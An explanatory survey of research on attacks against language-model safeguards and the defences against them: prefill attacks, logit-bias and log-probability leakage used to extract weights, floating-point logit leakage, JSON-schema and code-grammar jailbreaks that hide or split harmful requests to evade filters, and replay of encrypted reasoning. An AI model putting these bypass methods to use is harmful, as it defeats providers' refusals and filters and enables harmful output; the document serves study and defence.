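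Prefill can make a base model look safe. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests. When the researchers forced its answers to begin with "I cannot", the rate fell to 16.4%, and a slightly longer apology lowered it to 2.1%. Models learn from ordinary writing that text which starts by declining rarely goes on to help. Refusal training therefore only has to make such an opening likely, and the chat version of Llama 2 began its answers to 96.1% of the harmful requests with one of two stock phrases.

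The usual training methods do little to teach a model to stop once it has started a harmful answer. When people write example answers, they don't start giving instructions for a bomb and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on answers that the model generates itself, so once the model nearly always opens with a refusal to harmful requests, there are almost no harmful continuations to penalise.

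This shortcut often fails when someone else writes the opening. Without prefill, Llama 2's chat model gave a harmful answer close to zero percent of the time. The rate rose to 42.1% when the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, and to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

### Training a model to recover

The remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed is to train on answers that start badly and then turn into refusals. Each of these safety recovery examples combines a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The training minimises

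α · E[−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

where the second term uses ordinary requests x′ with the model's own original answers y′, to preserve its normal behavior. The constant α sets the balance between the two. Half of the time k is zero, which gives standard refusal training. Otherwise it is a random number up to 100, so the model practises refusing at many depths.

Further training on 256 such examples reduced the success rate of prefill attacks on Llama 2 from 42–57% to 2.8–4.5%. The model's scores on most tests of general ability hardly changed. The success rate of an attack that uses optimised strings of odd-looking text in the user's message also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4%, because such attacks typically work by making a helpful opening more likely. The retrained model remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data.

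For fine-tuning, the researchers had a separate idea. When they trained the original Llama 2 chat model on 100 harmful examples, its predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and six updates to the weights were enough to raise the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. A provider that runs the training can limit this. In their method, the gradient for the token at position t has the weight

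wₜ = 2σ(βₜ Δₜ),

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and Δₜ is the log-probability of that token under the original model minus its log-probability under the model in training. At the start, Δₜ is zero and the weight is 1, as in ordinary fine-tuning. As the customer's data makes the token more likely than it was originally, Δₜ becomes negative and the weight shrinks towards zero. A large βₜ makes this happen sooner, so the researchers used large values for the first five tokens and a small one for the rest.

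Fine-tuning Llama 2 on the harmful examples then produced an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% under ordinary fine-tuning. Honest customers' models did slightly worse at summarising conversations (a score of 50.1 instead of 51.7) and somewhat worse at school mathematics (37.4% accuracy instead of 41.7%). As with added safety data, the provider doesn't have to recognise the attack.

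### A test of 50 open-weight models

Prefill had been a known problem for more than two years when Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI published their study in February 2026. They tested 23 strategies for writing the forced opening against 50 open-weight models from six providers. The main test used 179 unambiguously harmful requests, most of them about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each strategy had five variants per request, for a total of 115 possible prefills per request.

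Two language models judged the answers without seeing the prefills. One rated from 0 to 5 how much an answer would help with the harmful activity, and the other labelled the answer harmful or not. For the main results, an attack counted as successful only if the first model gave a rating of at least 4 and the second labelled the answer harmful.

Struppek and colleagues report two success rates for each model. The first is for the single strategy that worked best on that model. Among six large recent models, it was over 90% for four, including Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, 74% for GLM-4.7, and about 32% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. The second rate counts a request as answered if any of the 115 prefills worked. It was close to 100% for nearly all the models and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

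Much of the difference between these rates comes from the number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts and a 90% chance in 115. Real attempts aren't independent, since a request that fails once is more likely to fail again, so the true increase is smaller. But any mistakes the judges make also accumulate, because a request counts as a success if even one of its 115 answers is wrongly labelled as one. Even the lower rate is based on five attempts per request, and the researchers chose the best strategy after seeing the results.

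They also sent each request 115 times without prefill, to separate the effect of prefill from that of repeated attempts. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests this way, so repetition alone could achieve most of the near-perfect success rate seen with prefill. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused plain requests much more reliably, so prefill accounted for most of the attack's success on those models.

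The relevant success rate depends on the attacker. Someone running a model at home can try all 115 prefills unobserved, though they still have to recognise a correct answer among the failures. A customer of a monitored API would leave a long record of harmful requests, so the success rate over a few attempts is more informative in that case. Simple prefills also worked much less often than the best ones. A generic promise to help worked on 19.6% of requests on average across the six models, compared with 73.7% for the strategy with the highest average.

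Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before the final answer, gave mixed results. Several produced harmful instructions in the chain of thought and then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these as successful attacks, which is right for an open-weight model because its user can read everything it generates. A hosted service that hides the chain of thought would have shown only the refusal.

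OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B resisted best when the forced text was in its chain of thought. In that case, it gave harmful answers to 25% of requests, even when a request counted as a success if any prefill worked. Making the model skip its chain of thought raised the rate to at least 99%. Its mathematics score also fell by 10 to 54 percentage points from 96.2%, but many harmful requests depend more on facts than on reasoning. A prefill tailored to the model preserved most of its mathematical ability and still succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

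The requests were mostly for general information, and the researchers didn't check whether the answers were technically correct. The results are therefore strong evidence that refusals fail under prefill, but weaker evidence about how much the answers would help an attacker.

### What happens inside the model

A model can answer a harmful request under prefill even when its activations indicate that the request is harmful. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, July 2026) shows this in the model Qwen2.5-1.5B. A short affirmative prefill reduced the model's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon also trained a probe on the activations at the last token of the prompt to score how harmful each request was, from 0 to 1. The requests that the model answered under prefill scored 0.975 on average, compared with 0.055 for harmless ones.

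The attack could not have changed these scores. In this kind of model, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, and the prefill comes after the prompt, so the activations at the end of the prompt are identical with and without the attack. Kwon showed by experiment that these activations already contained a clear signal of harm and that the model complied anyway.

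Further experiments located the failure early in the answer. While the model was answering, Kwon added back the direction in the activations that the probe associates with harm. Adding it over the first half of the answer, including the prefill, restored refusals to 42%, about the same as adding it over the whole answer. Adding it over the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength.

Kwon then blocked attention to the prefill during the early part of the answer. Attention is the part of the network that lets each new token draw on earlier ones. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, while blocking the same amount of attention to other tokens had no such effect. The same intervention on the base model, which had no refusal training to restore, reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. This suggests that a prefill works mainly because language models continue the text they are given, and that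 it doesn't need to switch off a safety mechanism. The same tendency explains why prefilling an opening bracket produces a JSON list.

#### Placing a detector on the prompt

A detector that reads only the prompt, or the activations at the end of it, gives the same result whether or not the customer adds a prefill. Kwon's probe flagged all the harmful requests and none of the ordinary ones. Kwon acknowledges that this is just the probe's normal accuracy, and that providers' input classifiers are also unaffected by prefills. The study explains why the end of the prompt is a good place to detect this attack.

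Building a detector that works on all kinds of harmful requests is harder. Kwon's probe, trained on AdvBench, gave similar requests an average score of 0.97, but harmful requests from another collection, with different wording, averaged only 0.49. It also flagged 12% of harmless requests that sound alarming, such as questions about killing a computer process. Training it on a second source of harmful requests made it more sensitive but raised the false alarm rate to 64%.

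Kwon ran the full set of internal experiments on only two small models, and nobody has repeated them on a frontier model. The basic attack also worked on larger models, reducing refusals from 98% to 24% on a 7-billion-parameter model and from 100% to 15% on a 14-billion-parameter one. A prompt-side detector has no special advantage against jailbreaks that disguise the request, because these change the text it reads.

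### Checking the answer as it grows

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started instead with activations during the answer. Using real users' conversations and jailbreaks, they found that harmful and harmless cases were hard to tell apart at the end of the prompt. A detector on the prompt will therefore miss some attacks that become obvious once the answer begins. Kwon's requests were plainly worded, so the two results are compatible.

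The method runs on the server while the model generates and does not change the weights. At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Refusal training teaches the model to decide at this marker whether to refuse, and it often refuses there even when the marker is inserted in the middle of a harmful answer. In one version of the method, the model continues the copy for up to 20 tokens, and the software stops the real answer if a refusal appears. In the other, a probe reads the activations at the inserted marker, and the copy generates no text.

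The researchers tested this with prefills of a few dozen to 2,500 tokens. On Gemma 2 9B with a 500-token prefill, the original model refused at most 1.3% of requests across four collections. A version trained with recovery examples refused between 47% and 61%, which shows that the remedy of Qi and colleagues weakens when the prefill is much longer than those in its training. Generating a short continuation raised refusals to between 79% and 94%, and the probe raised them to at least 99.7%. Claude Sonnet 4, which supported prefill at the time, refused less than 25% of AdvBench requests after a 100-token prefill. With the first version of the method, it refused over 95%, even after a 500-token prefill.

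The probe produced very few false alarms. Each check took about 25 milliseconds because the software could reuse computations the model had already done. The probe also remained effective after fine-tuning. Fifty training steps on Alpaca reduced the recovery-trained model's refusals from 90% to 10% at a depth of 100 tokens, while the probe stayed above 99% after 1,000 steps. The main drawback is that a user may receive some harmful text before a check stops the answer. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that, as with other filters, anyone who has the weights can run the model without the checks.

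*Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) describes a related approach in which the model itself reassesses the request and its answer so far at certain steps. It reports an overhead of less than 20%.

### Stronger training remedies

Protection that has to stay with the weights when they are shared must come from training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, a method that combines recovery examples with random removal of the refusal direction during training. Models rely heavily on this direction in their activations when they refuse, so removing it forces the model to learn to refuse without it. (This is a different group from the one behind *Attack via Overfitting*.) The results for Llama 3 8B show which part of the method matters against prefill.

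| Version of Llama 3 8B | Attack success rate with prefill |
|---|---|
| Original chat model | 86.8% |
| After more ordinary refusal training | 82.7% |
| After refusal training with recovery examples | 3.0% |
| After DeepRefusal | 0.4% |
| After DeepRefusal without recovery examples | 83.7% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the recovery examples. Neither ordinary refusal training nor removing the refusal direction on its own helped much.

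*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) provides further evidence for this. In engineering, a system fails closed if it denies access when part of it fails, like a lock that stays shut during a power cut. The paper's method finds a refusal direction, removes it, and trains the model to refuse by other means. It repeats this up to ten times, removing all the earlier directions each time, so that refusal doesn't depend on any single direction. After this training, jailbreaks written into the user's message succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average across five models.

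Without recovery examples, protection against prefill varied widely between models. The attack's average success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, and for three of the models it was at most 5.5%. But Llama 3 8B still gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. So a model can have many independent ways to refuse at the start of an answer and still not use them later on. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may need explicit training against prefill.

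Such training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Coalson and Hong tested four versions of Llama 3 8B on 50 requests that sound dangerous but aren't. The original answered 98% of them, the version with recovery examples 26%, DeepRefusal 70% and their own version 92%. But Xie and colleagues found that recovery examples alone caused fewer mistaken refusals than DeepRefusal, 20.0% against 28.5%. They had included alarming but harmless requests in the training data for both, which may explain why their results differ from Coalson and Hong's.

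*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead trains a model in stages on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It reports that this made the tokens of unsafe answers less likely at almost every position, with about 2.7 times the usual effect between tokens 20 and 100. Prateek Mittal, who worked with Qi on the original study, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary for stronger defences but not sufficient.

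### Anthropic's removal of prefill

A provider that controls its own API can stop accepting prefills. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which return an error if a request ends with the beginning of an assistant message. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 do the same, according to Anthropic's *Migration guide*.

Anthropic offered two main replacements for prefill. Developers can describe the opening or format they want in the system prompt, or they can use structured outputs, which constrain the answer to a schema during decoding. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* announced the second option in beta for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, so some developers could switch before they lost prefill. At least one developer also published a tool that automatically converts old prefills into system prompt instructions. Honest customers may get nearly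 the same result from these replacements, but attackers do not, because the model generates the opening itself and can refuse.

Older models such as Sonnet 4.5 still accepted prefills, and developers who replaced it with Sonnet 4.6 without changing their code got errors. But Anthropic eventually retires older models. Its *Claude Platform release notes* record that it retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, a few weeks before it launched Fable 5.1.

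The migration guide's prefill entry for Fable 5.1 gives no reason for the restriction. Safety is a plausible one, given how Sonnet 4 performed in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. There may also be a technical reason, since Fable 5.1 always sets its own amount of reasoning before it answers, and prefill could interfere with that.

Rejecting prefills at the API protects a hosted model against prefills of any length, regardless of how well its refusal training worked. According to Struppek and colleagues, other providers' APIs still allow prefills. An API restriction also doesn't protect open-weight models, because the people who run them assemble the chat template themselves.

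## Control over decoding: token probabilities, logit bias and output schemas

A customer who can't write the start of an answer may still be able to influence which tokens the decoding software picks. Many APIs have settings for this, and some also return each token's probability.

Suppose the only two possible openings are "Sorry", with a logit of 6, and "Sure", with a logit of 2. An option called logit bias lets the customer add a number bᵢ to the logit zᵢ of any token before the software applies the softmax formula:

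pᵢ = exp(zᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + bⱼ).

Without a bias, "Sorry" has a probability of about 98% and "Sure" about 2%. A bias of 4 on "Sure" makes them equally likely, and a bias of 8 reverses the original odds. If the software rules out "Sorry", which is equivalent to a bias of minus infinity, "Sure" becomes certain. The model computes the same two logits in every case, with the higher one for "Sorry", because the software changes only how the next token is chosen from them.

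Other settings work on the same scores. Temperature is a number that divides every logit, so setting it to 2 halves the gap in this example and raises the chance of "Sure" from 2% to 12%. Top-k and top-p limit the choice to the most likely tokens. A customer may be able to use such controls to learn things about the model that the provider keeps secret, or to get an answer that the model would otherwise have refused to give.

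### Reading hidden scores through the API

Token probabilities help attackers by showing progress that the text does not. Even if every reply is the same refusal, an attacker who sees the probabilities can tell that a small change to the prompt raised the probability of "Sure" from 2% to 3%, and can build on that change. Some automated jailbreaks need this information to work.

The scores also reveal something about the weights. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used them to extract part of several commercial models. At the end of the forward pass, a model has reduced the text to a list of h numbers, written g(p) for a prompt p. It multiplies this list by a matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, to get the logits:

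z = W · g(p).

The vocabulary is much larger than h. Meta's first LLaMA models had 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192, so their logits could not vary freely. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had three tokens, each prompt would give a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on one plane. An attacker who collected enough points could work out the plane. In a real model, the same calculation reveals h, a clue to the model's size, and the matrix W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

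No provider that Carlini and colleagues knew of published all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens and let customers set biases from −100 to 100, and these two features together were enough. A token's log probability is

yᵢ = zᵢ + bᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + bⱼ),

and the last term is the same for every token. If the customer gives an unlikely token i a bias B that lifts it into the top five, next to the model's usual first choice R, the unknown term cancels out:

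zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B.

Each query gives the scores of four more tokens relative to R, and the attacker repeats this across the vocabulary.

An API that hides log probabilities but allows logit bias still leaks the logits. In the earlier example, "Sure" loses with a bias of 3 and wins with a bias of 5, so the gap between the logits must lie between those numbers, and further queries can narrow it down. The best version of this method needed an average of 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API also returned log probabilities.

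OpenAI gave the researchers permission to attack five of its models. The researchers recovered the full matrices of two, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12, and found that h was 1,024 and 2,048. They spent $200 and $800 to find h for two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI confirmed these values but asked them not to publish them. They estimated that extracting the full matrices of these two models would cost $2,000 and $8,000, and did not do it.

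The attack did little direct harm. The researchers recovered one layer of the network, knew of no immediate practical use for it, and saw no obvious way to reach the other layers. But the attack was the first to extract exact information about the weights of a deployed language model of this kind, and it used only two minor convenience features of the interface.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers told them about the attack, to prevent it or make it more expensive. The paper discusses several defenses. A provider can refuse requests that combine logit bias with log probabilities, since the attack is about ten times cheaper with both. It can limit the number of biased queries per prompt, but must then track every customer's queries. It can add noise to the scores, which may make them less useful. It can also remove logit bias, but developers use it to control the form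 of an answer or to imitate the effect of fine-tuning.

Another proposal is to replace logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens. This prevents the extraction and preserves some legitimate uses, but customers may still be able to suppress refusals by putting "Sorry" on the list.

### Leakage through rounding

Even exact token probabilities don't reveal the overall level of the logits. Logits of 6 and 2 give the same probabilities as logits of 106 and 102, because only the differences matter. In ideal arithmetic, nobody outside could determine this level, however many biases they tried. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that real computers can leak it, even when the API returns only the chosen token.

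The leak comes from how computers round numbers. A calculator that keeps three significant digits can show steps of 0.01 below 10, but only steps of 0.1 above it. Adding 0.04 to 9.50 gives 9.54, while adding 0.04 to 10.0 gives 10.0. Someone who can see only whether the sum changed can therefore tell which side of 10 the original number was on. The number format in Chen and Gong's experiments behaves similarly, except that the steps double at powers of two, such as 16 and 32. An attacker uses biases to push two tokens' scores towards one of these boundaries, then checks whether a tiny extra bias changes which token wins. With one such query, the attacker can distinguish logits of 30 and 28 from logits of 29.875 and 27.875, although both pairs give identical probabilities.

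An attacker who knows the approximate range of the logits can recover two of them exactly with at most 52 queries. Otherwise, the attacker must search several ranges and check the candidates against each other. Chen and Gong tried this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, running on three widely used serving systems. They recovered the logits for all 128 test prompts on each system, using about 119 calls per prompt on average.

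They also extracted the whole output matrix of a toy model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens. This took about 14,300 token choices per prompt, nearly all of them used to find the differences between scores. At the same rate, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's, would need about 2.8 million choices per prompt.

Chen and Gong ran all of these models themselves. A commercial service would probably be harder to attack because it may process a customer's request together with varying numbers of others, which can slightly change the scores. When they changed the number of requests processed together, 15 of 16 recovered pairs came out differently. It is unknown how many deployed services leak in this way.

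The proposed repair subtracts the largest logit from all the others before adding any bias. Both pairs in the example then become 0 and −2, and later queries cannot be used to tell them apart. Serving software often subtracts the maximum anyway to prevent numerical overflow, but the repair only works if this happens before the bias is added. In Chen and Gong's tests, the original software gave different winners in 2,578 of 38,968 comparisons between versions of the same scores at different levels. Subtracting the maximum first reduced this to zero, while subtracting it after the bias had no effect.

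The repair hardly affects ordinary use. It changed none of the model's choices under 9,216 random biases, although it changed 369 of 3,168 choices when the researchers set the bias close to a tie. It does not hide the differences between logits, which an attacker can still find with the earlier method. To protect those as well, a provider has to restrict logit bias itself.

### How a schema can remove a refusal

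Developers can describe the exact form of an answer in a schema, for example a JSON object with a city's name in one field and its temperature in another, or in a more general set of rules called a grammar. In constrained decoding, the software works out at each step which tokens could still lead to a valid answer and rules out the rest. If A is the set of permitted tokens and P the model's ordinary distribution, the new probability of a permitted token v is

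P_A(v) = P(v) / Σ P(u), summed over all u in A,

and every other token has a probability of zero.

Restricting the output format rescales the probabilities of the remaining outputs, which can turn a small probability into a large one. Suppose a model gives 98% to a refusal in English, 1.8% to harmful code and 0.2% to harmless code. If the customer requires valid code, the refusal is excluded and the harmful code's share becomes 1.8 / 2.0, or 90%.

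Many schemas still leave room for a refusal, because the model can write one in a text field. But a schema can also dictate text by permitting only one value for a field, which the model must then include in its answer. This resembles prefill, except that the customer can fix text at any point in the answer and leave the rest open.

### Requests hidden in the schema

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) borrows two terms from computer networking. The prompt and the answer are the data plane, and the rules that govern the answer's form are the control plane. Safety filters usually read the data plane. In the paper's first attack, the prompt was harmless and a fixed value in the schema contained the harmful request, so the model wrote out the request itself and then answered it in a free field.

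On AdvBench, the attack succeeded 95.8% to 100% of the time against nine models protected by JBShield, a detector that examines the prompt. The detector made no difference to this attack, but on Llama 3.1 8B it reduced the success rate of five ordinary jailbreaks, the kind it was built to stop, to less than 1%.

A filter that checks the schema works much better. Applying Llama Guard 3, a small open-weight classifier from Meta, to the schema cut the attack's average success rate on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 95.8% to 7.9%. A provider that already screens prompts can therefore largely stop the simplest version of this attack by sending the schema to the same classifier.

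The second attack divides the request between the prompt and the schema so that neither part looks harmful, and relies on the model to put them together. Without a filter, it succeeded on average 94.3% to 99.5% of the time across five collections of harmful requests on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o judged the answers and counted an attack as successful only if the answer gave specific harmful help. Filters detected far fewer of these attacks:

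| Where the request was and what the filter read | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's moderation tool | GPT-4o as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request in the schema; filter reads the schema | 97.7% | 90.2% | 100% |
| Divided request; filter reads the schema | 1.7% | 0.0% | 8.1% |
| Divided request; filter reads prompt and schema | 28.6% | 0.2% | 24.2% |
| Parts sent in separate turns; filter reads only the current turn | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

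The third row is the most worrying for providers because the filter had all the information it needed and still missed most of the attacks. With GPT-4o as the filter, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o was 75.8%. The researchers calculated the filtered rates from the detection rates and the unfiltered success rates, which assumes that the filter is no better at catching attacks that would have worked than attacks that would have failed. Their main tests also didn't include a filter on the finished answer, where the harmful content would appear in readable form, so the figures describe systems that check only what the customer sends.

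The divided attack depends on the model's ability to reassemble the request, so greater capability made models more vulnerable to it. It worked 24% of the time on Llama 3 8B, compared with 84% for the first attack, apparently because the task was too hard for such a small model.

#### What the model does under the constraint

The researchers also examined token probabilities in one open-weight model, Phi-3.5-MoE. A plain harmful request produced a refusal with a probability close to 100%, and requiring JSON roughly halved that probability. With the forced text from the first attack, direct refusals disappeared, but other safe continuations remained likely. Harmful continuations became the most likely only when the researchers added a system prompt. So a schema can block the usual refusal without guaranteeing a harmful answer. The rest of the output depends on how well the model has learned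 to stay safe later in the answer.

Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing when harmful content begins to form, reduced the first attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 84% to 32% in a test of 50 requests. It reduced the success rate of AutoDAN-Turbo, a strong jailbreak written into the prompt, from 82% to 6%. But when the researchers combined the two attacks, the protected model still gave harmful answers 78% of the time. One difficulty is that the schema can also rule out the token that ends an answer, so a model that tries to stop may have to keep writing.

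#### Keeping a way to refuse

*When Grammar Guides the Attack* proposes several defences. A provider could run lightweight checks for suspicious schemas, such as those with an unusual amount of fixed text or little connection to the prompt. It could have a model review the schema, which works for the first attack but not reliably for the second. It could also train the model with a method like Circuit Breakers.

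The most direct proposal, which the researchers did not test, is to reserve a refusal token that no schema can rule out. In the two-token example, "Sorry" would keep its 98% probability whatever schema the customer supplied. The customer's program would then have to handle an occasional answer that doesn't fit the schema. This may be manageable, because programs that use these APIs already have to handle refusals. For example, when Anthropic's safety classifiers decline a request, its API reports this in a separate status field, so the program does not have to search the text for an apology.

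The researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attacks in early 2025 but could not see what either company had changed. The maintainers of XGrammar, widely used software for constrained decoding, acknowledged the problem.

### When an ordinary grammar is enough

In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (Zhang, Lu and Li, 2026), the prompt openly asks for malicious code, and the grammar is a standard description of a programming language. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the schema study.) The attack works because refusal training mostly teaches models to decline in sentences, and an English sentence is generally not a valid program, so the grammar blocks it.

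In June 2026, the three researchers reported testing ten models on 502 requests from the RMCBench and MalwareBench benchmarks. A language model judged whether each answer was harmful and, as a stricter test, whether the code did what was requested. In a sample of 100 answers, this model agreed with human judges 87% of the time on the first question and 85% on the second.

| Models and decoding | Harmful answers | Code that fulfils the request |
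|---|---|---|
| Five models run locally, ordinary decoding | 54.9% | 36.6% |
| The same models with a Python grammar | 81.8% | 54.6% |
| Five models used through APIs, ordinary decoding | 22.0% | 11.0% |
| The same models with a Python grammar | 67.4% | 36.6% |

The local models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, answered many of the requests even without an attack, which left less room for the grammar to increase harmful answers. The API models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B and two models from MiniMax, a Chinese developer. MiniMax-M2.5 had the largest change on RMCBench, where its harmful answers rose from 15.4% to 84.6%. The stricter measure, which is a better indicator of the danger, roughly tripled for the API models. But a model judged the code by reading it, so some of the programs might not have worked.

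GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini resisted better than the other API models because they often wrote a placeholder statement that does nothing. This protection depended on the grammar allowing that statement. When the researchers changed the grammar to exclude it, GPT-5's rate of harmful answers on RMCBench rose from 55.5% to 70.3%.

#### Training a harmless second choice

The proposed defence, CodeShield, teaches the model to write harmless programs unrelated to the request when it cannot refuse in words. The researchers call this honeypot code. They trained models on pairs of answers in which an English refusal was better than harmless code, and harmless code was better than harmful code. For a prompt p with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the training minimises

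−log σ(s(p, y⁺) − s(p, y⁻)), with s(p, y) = β log [P_new(y | p) / P_old(y | p)].

Here σ is again the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), P_old and P_new are the model's probabilities before and during training, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one.

The second comparison is the important one because the grammar discards refusals. In the example with a 98% probability of refusal, ordinary refusal training might raise that figure to 99%, but harmful code would still be nine times as likely as harmless code. CodeShield changes that ratio. If harmless code had a probability of 1.8% and harmful code 0.2%, the probability of harmful code would be only 10% once the grammar excluded refusals.

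The results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fit this explanation. Ordinary refusal training reduced harmful answers from 28.4% to 5.4% under normal decoding, but only from 83.1% to 77.4% under the grammar. CodeShield reduced them to 2.1% under normal decoding and 5.6% under the grammar. On two other small models, it reduced harmful answers under the grammar from 84.3% to 5.6% and from 66.7% to 7.9%.

To get around the defence, the researchers then let another AI model revise the grammar up to ten times per request. The highest rate of harmful answers in any of these tests was 12.6%. The harmless programs vary so much in structure that a grammar can't easily exclude them without also excluding what malicious code needs.

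The training's effect on programming performance varied between models. After the training, Llama 3 8B solved 46.9% of ordinary programming problems on the first attempt, down from 53.7%. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score fell by less than two percentage points, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose slightly. If a model misclassifies a developer's honest request as malicious, the developer could receive an irrelevant program with no explanation. Nobody has yet reported results for CodeShield on a large model.

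Zhang, Lu and Li exclude filters on the customer's input because someone running a model locally can switch them off and because they can slow down a hosted service. A provider that accepts the delay could reasonably use such a filter against this attack, since the malicious request is plainly visible in the prompt. The filter is much less useful when the request is split between the prompt and the schema.

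### Restrictions on decoding options

Companies have restricted several decoding options on their newer models. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quoted an error message stating that reasoning models do not support log probabilities, though other users still got some from GPT-5.1. In another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user reported that a chat version of GPT-5 accepted logit bias but not log probabilities, and that GPT-5 nano accepted only the default temperature. These are customers' tests of particular models, and neither user gave OpenAI's reasons.

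Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 return an error if a customer changes temperature, top-p or top-k from the default, according to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026). Anthropic tells customers to leave out the same settings with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The release notes give no safety reason for the restriction, but it may have some safety benefit because customers can't use a high temperature to make unlikely response openings more common. Carlini and colleagues had also warned that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might leak logits through repeated queries.

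Anthropic has also stopped customers from forcing some models to use a tool. A tool is a function, such as a database search, that the model can call by writing a request in a set format. With forced tool use, the model must make such a call and can't reply in ordinary text. Anthropic introduced the restriction with Claude Fable 5.1, and its *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists it for that model too. Customers can instead explain in the prompt when the model should use the tool, but the model can still reply in text, including to refuse.

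Anthropic does not present this as a safety measure. LiteLLM, which makes software that connects applications to different providers' models, gives a technical reason: Fable 5.1 always generates thinking text before its answer, and a forced call would skip that step.

Customers who need an exact format can still use Anthropic's structured outputs, which became generally available in January 2026. Neither the schema study nor the study of code grammars included a Claude model. The schema study left them out because, according to the paper, Anthropic's API did not offer structured outputs.

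## Encrypted reasoning that could be replayed to another model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show API customers at most a summary of a reasoning model's chain of thought. Because the model may need the full text again in the next turn, the provider sends it to the customer encrypted, and the customer's software sends it back. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, August 2026) showed that a customer could give the encrypted text to a weaker model from the same provider and have it write out the hidden reasoning.

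### Why providers hide the reasoning

The main reason is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but a competitor can do the same without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also says Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected US allegations of this kind in September and called distillation a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

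Reasoning is better training data than answers alone because it contains the steps that lead to the answer. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers had only rough reconstructions of GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning. A small model trained on these scored 76.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 68.4% for one trained on the answers alone.

Providers also have safety reasons for hiding a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* treats distillation as a safety issue because a distilled model may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. The reasoning may also contain harmful material. Developers train models to keep it out of their answers but are reluctant to train it out of the reasoning, because doing so might make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

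### What the encryption guarantees

In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that many API conversations are stateless. The server keeps nothing between requests, and the customer's software sends the whole conversation each time. This saves storage and suits customers who don't want the provider to retain their data. A provider could instead keep the reasoning on its own servers and look it up when the conversation continues.

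No provider has published its exact scheme, but the blocks appear to use authenticated encryption. With a secret key K, the server turns the reasoning r and some associated data d into a ciphertext c and a tag t:

(c, t) = Encrypt(K, r, d).

Associated data is information that the tag covers but that the server doesn't need to encrypt. When the block comes back, the server checks the tag before it uses the contents:

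Decrypt(K, c, t, d) = r if the tag matches, and an error otherwise.

Someone without the key can't read the reasoning, alter it or forge a new block. Green tried changing the encrypted data and always got an error.

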